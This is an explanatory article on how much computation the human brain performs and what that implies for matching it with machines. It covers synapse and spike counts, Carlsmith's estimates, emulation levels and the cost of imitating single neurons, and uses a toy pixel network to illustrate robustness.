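# How much the human brain computes, whether human-level AI must compute as much, and whether smaller networks are less robust

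## What is being compared when a brain is compared with a computer?

For more than half a century, people have tried to express the human brain's work as a number of arithmetic operations per second. Such a number would help estimate how much computing power a machine would need to do what people do. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-making organisation then called Open Philanthropy, frames the question in terms of tasks. A task in this sense is a relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a software problem and producing, within an hour, code that solves it. The machine has to reproduce that relation, but it need not be conscious or work internally like a brain.

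### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The brain's main signalling cells are neurons. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals from other neurons, and one long fibre, the axon, that carries the neuron's own signals away. The axon splits at its far end, and each branch stops just short of another neuron, at a junction called a synapse.

Pumps in the neuron's outer membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms inside the cell different from those outside, which produces a voltage. When incoming signals push the voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms rush in and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, where it can release chemicals that cross the gap and push the next neuron's voltage up or down. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of that push in a single number,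 the synaptic weight. A spike through a synapse with a large positive weight makes the next neuron much more likely to fire, while a negative weight makes it less likely to fire. The weights change with experience, which is a large part of how a brain learns. Brains also signal in other ways, for instance through chemicals that spread across whole groups of cells.

The usual figure of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) showed that, with so small a sample, the true average could lie anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. A later count of five elderly women's brains, by the same technique, implies 61 to 73 billion. These differences hardly matter for estimates that aim only at the right power of ten. Synapses are harder to count. Carlsmith puts them at 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron and 10^14 to 10^15 (a hundred trillion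 to a quadrillion) overall. *Number of synapses in cortex*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological quantities, gives 1.5 × 10^14 for just the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

How often neurons fire is even less certain. Some can fire more than 100 times a second, but the average is far lower, and the best argument for this is based on energy. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, estimated that one spike in the human cortex uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, and that only about 13% of the cortex's energy is available for spikes after upkeep. Across 19 billion cortical neurons, that allows 0.16 spikes per second each, or one every six seconds. When Lennie chose values for the uncertain quantities that made each spike use less energy, the figure rose to 0.94. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) gives a much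 higher average, 4 per second. This conflicts with Lennie's estimates, since even with the lower energy use per spike, 3.1 spikes per second in every cortical neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings from living brains may also overstate the average, because electrodes find active cells more easily than silent ones. Carlsmith gives the energy argument the most weight and uses 0.1 to 1 spike per second.

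The human brain runs on about 20 watts, according to *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. It makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses a fifth of the body's energy. Concentrating on a hard task raises the brain's consumption by only about 5% over rest, as Quanta Magazine reports from a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and colleagues.

### Counting the operations of a small network

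The artificial networks that people now compare with brains descend from a simplified model of the neuron. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts that in 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed treating each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that a network of such devices can calculate. Modern networks still use simple units joined by weights, but these units usually pass on graded numbers instead of all-or-nothing pulses.

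Take a network small enough to work through by hand. Its input is a strip of three pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and its job is to detect the pattern white, black, white. It has two intermediate units, A and B, and one output:

- A = (2 × left) + (−1 × middle) + (1 × right) − 1
- B = (−1 × left) + (2 × middle) + (−1 × right) + 1
- Output = (1 × A) + (−2 × B) − 1

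If A or B is negative, the network replaces it with zero. An output above zero means the pattern is there. For the strip 1, 0, 1, A is 2 and B is −1, which becomes 0, so the output is 1 and the answer is yes. For an all-white strip, A and B are both 1, so the output is −2 and the answer is no. The network gets all eight possible black-and-white strips right.

The network has eleven parameters, of which eight are weights it multiplies by and three are constants it adds at the end of each line. Calculating A takes three multiplications and three additions, and so does calculating B. The output takes two of each. The total is 16 floating point operations (FLOP), or two for each weight. This count leaves out the replacement of negative numbers, as is usual. The same rule of thumb works for much larger networks, provided they use each weight once per input.

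FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s measures how fast it is done. This network takes 16 FLOP to examine a strip, so a machine that examines ten strips a second needs 160 FLOP/s. A machine capable of only 16 FLOP/s would do the same work per strip but finish one a second. Researchers who ask how much the brain computes nearly always want a rate, because a person has to recognise a face or answer a question within a certain time.

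A person could choose these eleven parameters by hand, but larger networks get theirs from training. A program runs the network on an example, measures the error, works out which way to adjust each parameter to reduce it, makes small changes, and repeats the process with the next example. Working out the changes takes roughly twice as much computation as the run itself, so one training step would take about 48 FLOP for the strip detector, compared with 16 for a run. A hundred thousand steps would take 4.8 million FLOP. Training real systems also takes far more computation than running them once. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify an image and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

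Estimates of the brain's FLOP/s describe what a grown brain does from moment to moment, so they correspond to running an artificial network rather than training it. They don't directly measure the computation needed to produce a grown brain. The distinction between training and running is also less clear in a brain, which keeps adjusting its synapses while it works, whereas an artificial network's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. The common comparison between a synapse and a parameter is therefore loose. Both hold an adjustable strength that shapes how one unit affects another, but little beyond that similarity is certain.

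### What FLOP/s leaves out

Fetching two numbers from memory often takes a processor far more energy than adding them. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures for modern hardware: adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take about 1.3 nanojoules, more than 60,000 times as much. Two machines with the same FLOP/s can therefore differ greatly in what they get done, depending on how much memory they have, how fast data moves between memory and processor (the bandwidth), and how the designers arranged the parts. Most computers keep memory and processor apart, whereas in a brain the synapse that stores a weight also applies it.

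Memory has limited brain simulations before arithmetic did. Carlsmith reports that Eugene Izhikevich could not store the roughly 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights in his simulated brain, so he had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith assumes in his own estimates that memory and bandwidth are adequate. Even if his estimates are right, they are therefore not enough to determine whether a particular computer could do a brain's work.

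A more basic objection concerns the unit itself. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* calls assigning a FLOP/s figure to a nervous system "at least not trivial, or at worst a mismeasurement". This would be a serious objection to a claim that neurons perform floating point operations, but Carlsmith estimates how many such operations would be enough for a computer to do the brain's tasks. That question is sensible however the brain itself does them, though it may be hard to answer.

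### Three tests of generalisation

Anyone who claims that a machine matches people at a task must specify the inputs. A network that has only memorised its training examples has learned nothing useful. Generalisation is good performance on inputs not used in training, and some tests of it are harder than others.

The easiest case is new data of the same kind as the training data. Suppose the strip detector was trained on photographs of printed strips in good light. A new photograph from the same room might give the inputs 0.95, 0.05, 1. The output is 0.85, so the answer is still yes. Most test scores that developers publish measure performance on roughly this kind of data.

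Suppose dimming the lamp halves the brightness of every pixel, so the pattern white, black, white becomes 0.5, 0, 0.5. A person still sees the same pattern, but the network's output falls to −0.5 and it fails to detect the pattern. This is a distribution shift, meaning that the inputs in use differ in kind from the inputs in training. Images from another hospital's scanner or questions in an unfamiliar format could also cause errors this way, without anyone intending it.

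An adversarial example is made deliberately, by someone who knows the detector's weights and can work out which change to each pixel will lower the output. Here, that means darkening the two white pixels by 0.3 and lightening the black one by 0.3. The strip is now 0.7, 0.3, 0.7, which is still plainly light, dark, light, but the output drops from 1 to −0.6. Any one of these changes alone would have left the answer right, but together they make it wrong because they all push the output the same way. With only three pixels the changes have to be visible, but a photograph has so many pixels that changes too faint to notice can add up to the same effect.

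A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. In 2020 image networks could sort pictures into 1,000 categories with roughly human accuracy, but Carlsmith (2020) pointed out in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* that they were still vulnerable to adversarial examples and other failures of generalisation. He reproduced pairs of images that people put in the same category and networks did not, and pairs for which the reverse was true. "Robustness" covers performance under both distribution shift and deliberate attack, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

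### From brain estimates to dates

The best-known use of brain estimates has been to predict when machines would equal people. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began making such predictions in the early 1970s, when the computers available to AI researchers performed about a million operations per second. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought the computers were far too slow. He compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and estimated that matching the brain would take 10^12 operations per second. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a machine in about ten years.

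There was no such project, and Moravec's estimates rose. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, and got 10^13; in the 1990s a different way of scaling gave 10^14. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) compared the 10^14 estimate with a century of falling computer prices. He argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which the trend suggested would happen in the 2020s. Besides speed, he allowed for memory, at one byte per synapse, and he expected large computers at the factory to do the training and cheap robots to run the results. He expected software to keep pace, because AI programs had tended to improve as fast as researchers got better hardware.

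The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar forecast from a different calculation. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The 200 is the weak point, since it is hundreds of times the average firing rate that the brain's energy supply seems to allow. His appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005) used 10^16 for a simulation of what each brain region does, and 10^19 for one that includes the finer behaviour of every neuron and connection. He predicted there that $1,000 would buy enough computing for the lower figure around 2023. In his Scientific American article *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he moved that date to about 2020 and predicted that people would have largely mastered the software by 2029.

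Kurzweil has kept to his prediction of 2029, but it is unclear how much computation he assumed it would require. In a 2024 Science Friday interview, *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, he recalled having assumed that human abilities needed "about a trillion calculations per second", one ten-thousandth of his 2005 figure. He may have meant a trillion calculations per second per dollar, the unit of the price chart he was describing. A $1,000 computer would then perform 10^15 calculations per second, which is much closer to his 2005 figure.

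People still disagree about what the estimate of the brain's computation implies for machines. Kurzweil's 2008 article treats it as a requirement, calling the brain's processing power "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence. Carlsmith treats it as evidence of how much computation would be enough, which doesn't show how little would be enough. If the brain computes inefficiently, machines might match people with far less. Skeptics reply that the small systems offered as proof appear to match people only because they were tested on familiar kinds of input. The strip detector, for example, is right about every black-and-white strip but wrong when the lamp is dimmed.

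## What does counting synapses and neurons give?

Kurzweil multiplied the number of neurons by the connections per neuron and the calculations per connection. Carlsmith calls this general approach the mechanistic method: count the brain's parts, estimate how many operations it takes to model each one, and multiply. His own version divides the brain's work into several tasks and estimates the computation for each separately. He trained as a philosopher, not a neuroscientist, and relied heavily on conversations with more than 30 experts.

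Modelling all the chemistry inside every neuron would take far more computation than any machine can supply. Carlsmith leaves most of it out, arguing that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that received the same signals and sent the same replies could replace the cell, even if it worked differently inside. Replacing every cell that matters with such a model would produce a system that performs the brain's tasks. The estimate therefore has to cover the computation needed to model spikes crossing synapses, whether each neuron fires, learning, and any other signals cells exchange.

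### Spikes crossing synapses

Carlsmith starts from his ranges of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Multiplying the two low figures gives 10^13 spikes through synapses per second, and multiplying the two high ones gives 10^15. (A single spike counts many times here, once for each synapse it reaches.)

Modeling one of these arrivals takes at least one FLOP. A spike is all-or-nothing, so the model only has to add the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, whereas the strip detector needed both a multiplication and an addition for each weight. The addition also doesn't need to be as precise as a standard FLOP, which works on 32-bit numbers. One study that Carlsmith cites estimated that a synapse's strength holds at least 4.7 bits of information, and he guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

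Real synapses are more complicated. A spike releases its chemical signal only some of the time, with a probability that varies from synapse to synapse. Carlsmith thinks a model could imitate this with little computation by drawing random numbers from a simple distribution, though the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him it was an open question whether the brain uses the randomness in more complex ways. A spike's effect also lasts some milliseconds, as channels in the receiving cell open and then close, so two spikes that arrive close together add up differently from two that arrive far apart. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP per spike for this rise and fall, while two of Carlsmith's experts thought a model could summarise it easily or ignore it. Carlsmith uses 100 FLOP as his upper figure, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves some margin.

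At 1 FLOP per arrival, the low count of spikes gives 10^13 FLOP/s. At 100 FLOP, the high count gives 10^17.

### Why idle synapses cost nothing

This calculation counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, which at the assumed rates happens once every one to ten seconds. Many brain simulations instead advance in fixed steps, often of one millisecond, and update every synapse at every step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With a thousand steps a second, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second. Even at one FLOP per update, that is 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as counting only when spikes arrive.

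Counting computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives is reasonable if nothing relevant changes there between spikes, since adding zero to a neuron's voltage has no effect. For example, a large 2009 cortex simulation by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, cited by Carlsmith, updated its neurons at every clock tick but its synapses only when spikes arrived. Artificial networks on ordinary chips do waste computation multiplying by zero, but Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem that better hardware could reduce.

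The assumption would fail if a synapse had to keep computing between spikes, for example because slow chemical changes after one spike alter its response to the next. Carlsmith acknowledges that his estimate depends heavily on this choice. It matters more than whether a spike takes 1 FLOP or 100.

### Deciding when to fire

There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, so one might expect firing decisions to add almost nothing. But a neuron may fire at any moment, and a model usually has to check at every step whether it does. The cost per neuron then depends on how detailed the model is and how short its steps are. Carlsmith compares several models, rounding the number of neurons up to 10^11:

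| Model of the neuron | Cost of each step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 100 | about 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's model | 13 FLOP every millisecond | about 10^4 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 120 FLOP every 0.1 millisecond | about 10^6 | about 10^17 |

The threshold unit replaces a negative total with zero, as units A and B did in the strip detector. Izhikevich's model uses two equations to calculate how the neuron's voltage changes over time. It can reproduce firing patterns of real neurons that simpler spiking models don't, such as firing more and more slowly under a steady input. The Hodgkin-Huxley model uses more equations to calculate how different charged atoms flow through the membrane.

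To find out which model is good enough, researchers test how well each predicts a real neuron's spikes. In one review, simplified models predicted 60 to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells, a common type of cortical neuron, and 60 to 100% of those of another type. These results are good, but they come from cells in a dish, where the experimenter injected current straight into the cell body and so bypassed any processing in the dendrites, which could be considerable. Nobody knows how accurate the predictions need to be, because nobody knows what tasks most neurons help perform. A model might predict many spikes and still miss what matters for the task. Carlsmith compares this to predicting the volume and turn-taking of a conversation without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

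With so little decisive evidence, estimates depend heavily on where people place the burden of proof. Some neuroscientists start from a simple model that has had some success and want evidence that it omits something important, while others assume the cell's full complexity matters until shown that some of it can be left out. Carlsmith leans towards the first group. He thinks a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron would be more than the brain's tasks require. His range runs from 10^13 FLOP/s, based on the threshold unit, to 10^17 FLOP/s, based on the Hodgkin-Huxley model.

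Even these figures may be too high for the models they describe, because a program might not need to check every neuron at every step. It could collect a neuron's inputs over a short period and work out all at once which spikes would have resulted. Sarpeshkar counts 1,200 FLOP for a firing decision, enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model for one millisecond, but appears to count them only when the neuron fires. At 0.1 to 1 spike per second, that comes to about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

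A better test would be to build a complete nervous system from simple model neurons and see whether it behaves properly. The obvious candidate is the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons and whose wiring diagram was published in 1986. As of 2020, no simulated worm behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes models based on the wiring diagram and placed in simulated bodies, which now reproduce specific behaviours. Simple model neurons have therefore yet to pass this test. But the slow progress is not evidence that neurons need models that take a lot of computation, because computing power does not seem to have been the main obstacle for so small an animal.

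### Learning and other signals

The estimate so far treats synaptic weights as fixed. In a living brain they change, and because learning new tasks is one of the brain's abilities, the estimate must include the computation that learning requires.

The simplest learning rules strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, and each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. Gradient descent, the usual way of training artificial networks, would roughly double the computation needed to run the network by Carlsmith's count, or triple it by the count used for the strip detector. In a more elaborate model by the theorists Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi, each synapse has several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't quickly overwrite old ones. Carlsmith very tentatively estimates that this model takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as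 one with a single number per synapse.

His upper figure for learning is again 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse. His lower figure is less than one, because some of the changes in learning are rare. In adult mice, for instance, only 3 to 5% of dendritic spines (the small bumps on dendrites where many synapses form) appeared or disappeared over two weeks. The range for learning is therefore from below 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

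Learning could still take a lot of computation even if synapses rarely change, because each synapse might have to keep a continuous record of recent activity that determines whether it changes. A model would then have to update every synapse every millisecond, which brings back the 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second. The figure could grow further if, as the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested, the brain also learns by adjusting the channels in its membranes, which far outnumber synapses. Carlsmith considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in the method.

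He adds nothing for any other kind of signal. Some chemical messengers spread slowly through whole groups of cells, and a neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet of them. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, also take part in signalling, but they are only about as numerous as neurons and use far less energy. Counting each one as a neuron would probably increase the total by less than a factor of two.

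Electrical synapses are harder to dismiss. They pass current directly from one cell to another, and a model may have to update them at every step. If ordinary synapses receive about one spike per second and the model takes a thousand steps per second, electrical synapses would have to be about a thousand times rarer than ordinary ones to require less computation. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because experts treat their role as minor. That is weak evidence, as he partly concedes, because what neuroscientists emphasise also depends on what their instruments can measure.

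### The total

Synapses, firing decisions and learning each come to roughly 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Their sum would be three times that, but Carlsmith uses the same range for the total because the inputs are too rough to justify the factor of three.

Three separate calculations give the same range, but they are not independent. Carlsmith started from one FLOP per spike through a synapse, then noted how much an extra factor of 10 to 100 would cover. For synapses, the range spans a factor of ten thousand: 10 for the number of synapses, 10 for the firing rate and 100 for the FLOPs per spike. Better measurements could narrow the first two, but narrowing the third depends on knowing which details of a synapse matter.

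After also considering other methods, Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for a machine to match the brain at its tasks, given suitable software, which he warns could be very hard to create. He puts the probability that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10%. These probabilities are his own judgments, not the output of a statistical model. The first figure is in the middle of the mechanistic range, counting in powers of ten. The second is ten thousand times the top of that range and is based more on arguments about how much computation the brain's energy supply could support.

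The two statements allow for a probability of nearly one half that the brain's tasks need more than 10^15, the single number people often take from them. Carlsmith also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been more sympathetic to low estimates than the field as a whole.

### Copying a brain is a different goal

Much higher figures come from research on whole brain emulation, the idea of scanning a particular brain and running a model of it so faithful that it behaves as the original would. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out what this would take, following a workshop they held in Oxford in 2007. They describe eleven levels of detail, from broad functional modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll, most participants expected that a successful emulation would need one of these three:

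| Level | What the model follows | Calculation | Published FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | The firing of each neuron and the state of each synapse | 10^15 connections × 10 FLOP × 1,000 steps per second | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | Also voltages, currents and channels in each small compartment of a cell | 10^15 compartments × 1,000 FLOP × 10,000 steps per second | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of about 100 substances in each compartment | 10^18 quantities × 1,000 FLOP × 10,000 steps per second | 10^25 |

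Carlsmith noticed an error in the first row, whose factors multiply to 10^19, not 10^18. The corrected figure is far above his own. With the same 10^15 synapses and 10 FLOP per event, but one spike per second, he would get 10^16. The remaining factor of 1,000 comes from updating every synapse each millisecond instead of only when a spike arrives.

The jump to 10^22 and 10^25 comes instead from modeling much more of what happens inside each cell. Extrapolating from the falling price of supercomputers, Sandberg and Bostrom expected a million dollars to buy enough processing power for the first level by 2019, but not until 2033 for the second and 2044 for the third. A less detailed model that averages over whole groups of neurons would need only 10^15 FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's central figure. Only two participants were more optimistic about such high-level models.

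They had good reason to want more detail, because an emulation has to reproduce a particular person. For Sandberg and Bostrom, success includes keeping most of that person's memories and skills, and producing activity more like the original brain's than any other brain's. A machine that only has to match human performance needs to be able to learn a language or plan a journey, but it doesn't have to reproduce any one person's memories, skills or brain activity.

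Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make up an answer. A true emulation would recall the event or report that it had no such memory, because it would contain the same internal causes as the original brain. The diary holds far too little information to recover those causes.

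Copying a system's internal workings can also take far more computation than doing what the system does. Carlsmith gives the example of the V100, a graphics chip with about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14, so the estimate is about 200,000 times too high. Transistors differ from neurons, so the example doesn't show that brain estimates are wrong by a similar factor. But even if copying a brain required 10^25 FLOP/s, a machine might need far less to do the same work.

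### How much do other estimates add?

*Brain performance in FLOPS*, AI Impacts' survey of published estimates, gives a range of 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. The survey includes the three emulation levels, an estimate below 10^15 from comparisons with AI systems, and an estimate of roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 converted from the brain's signal traffic. Most of the other estimates come from a table in Sandberg and Bostrom. AI Impacts has not reviewed those and thinks some are not credible. It has not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015.

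The width of that range is a poor measure of the real uncertainty. The top figure, 10^28, comes from a calculation that treats the states of microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, as bits that switch within nanoseconds. That figure is itself in doubt, since Carlsmith reports the same author's estimate as 10^21, ten million times lower. Agreement among the more conventional estimates is also weak evidence that they are right. Many of them multiply the number of synapses by firing rate, as Carlsmith does, and differ mainly in the numbers they put in, so they would share any error in that method.

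Recent work mostly reuses these figures. Sharma's *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) calculates how much machine computation a civilisation's energy supply could support and expresses it in human brains, at 10^16 FLOP/s each. The figure and its range of 10^15 to 10^17 come from earlier publications, including Sandberg and Bostrom's, although the levels their workshop favoured begin at 10^18. The brain unit works as the rough yardstick Sharma calls it, but it adds no evidence about brains. Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) mentions counting basic operations, as Carlsmith and Bostrom have done, as one way to measure a future population of AI minds. Shiller counts individuals instead, partly because it is hard to know what different numbers of operations mean.

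Zanichelli and colleagues provide evidence about hardware more than about the brain's FLOP/s. They report that memory and the speed of connections between chips, rather than raw processing power, are now the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom had expected processing to be the more serious problem. Zanichelli and colleagues also report that large clusters of graphics chips have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, using simplified neurons. A simulation of that size shows that computers can handle the arithmetic, but not that its simplified neurons could do a brain's work. Which biological details a faithful model needs is still "a central, unresolved question", according to the paper.

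## How far wrong could that count be?

The range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s assumes that no neuron needs a more detailed model than Hodgkin and Huxley's, which treats the whole cell as a point with one voltage. Cortical neurons have long, branching dendrites, and the voltage can differ from one branch to another. If the branches do much calculating of their own, even the top of the range could be far too low. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the largest uncertainty about firing decisions. He cites recordings from living animals in which dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies. Spikes use scarce energy, so the dendritic ones presumably do something useful.

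### Imitating one neuron

One of the highest estimates comes from an attempt to replace a single neuron with an artificial network. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London started with a detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron from the deeper part of the rat cortex. They sent random spikes to the model's synapses, recorded when it fired, and trained artificial networks to predict its output from the same input.

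According to Nautilus, a network with a single intermediate unit can imitate a neuron that only adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. Imitating the pyramidal cell took seven layers of 128 units each. That network scored 0.991 out of 1 at telling milliseconds with a spike from milliseconds without one, and it accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell body's voltage.

Seven layers of 128 units may not sound like much computation, but every unit in the first layer reads all 1,278 of the model's synaptic inputs at 35 successive time steps. Carlsmith counts the multiplications as follows:

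- First layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128, or about 5.7 million
- Other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or about 3.4 million

Carlsmith rounds the total up to 10 million multiplications. Each comes with an addition, and the network does all of this once per millisecond, so one cell takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. At that rate, 10^11 neurons would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of the mechanistic range. Running the detailed cell model itself would take even more, since the network that imitated it ran about 2,000 times faster. He guesses, very loosely, that a whole brain of such models would need 10^24 FLOP/s.

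Most of the difficulty comes from one kind of channel, the NMDA receptor. Other channels at a synapse open when the chemical signal arrives, whatever the neighbouring synapses are doing. An NMDA receptor also needs the local voltage to be high already, because at rest a magnesium ion plugs it. If enough nearby synapses are active, the voltage rises, the magnesium leaves and more current flows in. That raises the voltage further and unplugs more channels. This can cause a sudden jump in voltage across a whole stretch of dendrite, called an NMDA spike.

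The standard formula multiplies the NMDA channel's conductance (how easily current passes through it) by a factor B. At the magnesium concentration these models use, B = 1 / (1 + e^(−γV) / 3.57), where V is the local voltage in millivolts and γ sets how sharply the channel responds to it. With γ at 0.07, for illustration, B is 0.026 in a resting branch at −70 millivolts and 0.47 at −20 millivolts, so the same chemical signal has about 18 times as much effect on the conductance at −20. A network that predicts the cell has to account for which inputs arrived close together in place and time. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from their model of the cell, a network with one intermediate layer of 128 units was enough to predict it.

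Two corrections lower the estimate while accepting the experiment's results. The first concerns the network's input layer, which takes in spikes, so nearly all of its inputs are zero in any given millisecond. Carlsmith's count for synapses excludes multiplications by zero. Excluding them here too leaves only the later layers, which take about 7 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell. The second correction is that only about a fifth of the brain's neurons are in the cortex. Most of the others are tiny cells in the cerebellum with a handful of inputs each, and simulating them hardly requires a network built to imitate a large pyramidal cell. Together these corrections give about 10^20 FLOP/s, still a thousand times the top of the range.

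The network may not need to be so large. Beniaguev and colleagues describe the size of theirs as an upper bound, since a more thorough search might find a smaller one. They also set a demanding target, which was to predict the timing of each spike to the millisecond. Earlier studies had easier targets and did well with much simpler models of dendrites. In one that Carlsmith lists, a two-layer network explained 94% of the variance in a detailed pyramidal cell model, and a single-layer network explained 82%.

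Neuroscientists disagree about whether the timing of individual spikes matters or only the firing rate, which is how many spikes a neuron fires over a short period. Reproducing firing rates is easier and may be enough. In one large simulation, adding a single spike completely reorganised the network's firing within half a second. Real brains keep working despite noise that shifts when spikes occur, which suggests that they don't usually depend on very precise timing. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many contexts, though not all.

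### Human and rat neurons

The question returned to the news in July 2026, when Xinhua's *Study finds individual human brain cells capable of complex computations* (2026) reported that human neurons can do more complex computations than those of other mammals. According to Hebrew University's press release, *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026), the finding comes from a paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences by Ido Aizenbud, Daniela Yoeli and others, including Beniaguev and his two earlier co-authors. The paper's preprint, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, compares human neurons only with rat neurons, and does so using computer models of the cells rather than living ones.

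The team built 24 models from the reconstructed shapes of pyramidal cells, 12 human and 12 rat, with three cells of each species from each of four levels of the cortex. All the models had the same basic membrane properties, but the human and rat cells had different synapses. They adjusted the random input so that every cell fired about once a second. For each cell, they ran 12,000 ten-second simulations and trained a three-layer network on 10,000 of them. They used the same network design for every cell and counted a cell as more complex if the network predicted it less accurately.

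Their index is based on the AUC, the score Beniaguev and colleagues used. The AUC is the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike higher than a randomly chosen one without. The index is log10(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2, which is 0 for an AUC of 0.999 and 1 for an AUC of 0.9. Human cells averaged 0.3803 and rat cells 0.2244. The 24 values in *FCI neuron TCNs*, the data release for the published version, give the same averages.

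Those averages convert back to AUCs of about 0.994 for human cells and 0.997 for rat cells, so the network predicted both species well but made about twice as many ranking errors on human cells. Scores this close to 1 make the network look more accurate than it is, because silent milliseconds far outnumber spikes. If a cell fires once a second, an AUC of 0.994 means that about six of the 999 silent milliseconds in each second outrank the typical real spike, compared with three for the rat cells. Some of these may be only a millisecond or two away from a real spike.

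Both the shape of the human cells and their synapses contributed to the gap between the species. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave every cell rat synapses, the gap narrowed but did not close. The total surface area of the dendrites alone explained 74% of the variation in the index. Human synapses had more NMDA conductance and a steeper response to voltage. On one branch of a human cell, about 35 human-type synapses firing together were enough to set off the sharp jump in voltage, while 50 rat-type synapses were not. Changing only the conductance or only the steepness made little difference. The evidence that human NMDA receptors respond more steeply is mixed, and the preprint cites a study that suggests otherwise.

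These results don't give a new figure for the brain's FLOP/s. The released networks take up 59 megabytes each at four bytes per weight, so they have roughly 15 million weights. Using each weight once per millisecond takes 3 × 10^10 FLOP/s, close to the figure for the seven-layer network. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a review from the same research group, reports that human cells were harder to predict at every network depth it compares, but neither work shows how much more computation would remove the extra errors. The input was also random, so the results describe what a cell could do with any pattern of spikes, while a working brain may send it only a few kinds. *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the Hebrew University brain research centre where Beniaguev worked, leaves open which of these abilities the brain uses.

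### How much can branches add?

A dendrite's shape may limit how much computation it adds. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes 1 FLOP, and the step that turns a total into a response (a non-linearity) takes 10. A neuron without dendrites then takes 1,010 FLOP each time it processes its inputs. Carlsmith compares this with a neuron that has ten dendritic subunits, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own non-linearity before passing the result to the cell body:

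| | Neuron without dendrites | Neuron with ten subunits |
|---|---|---|
| In the dendrites | none | 10 × (100 + 10) = 1,100 |
| In the cell body | 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Total FLOP | 1,010 | 1,120 |

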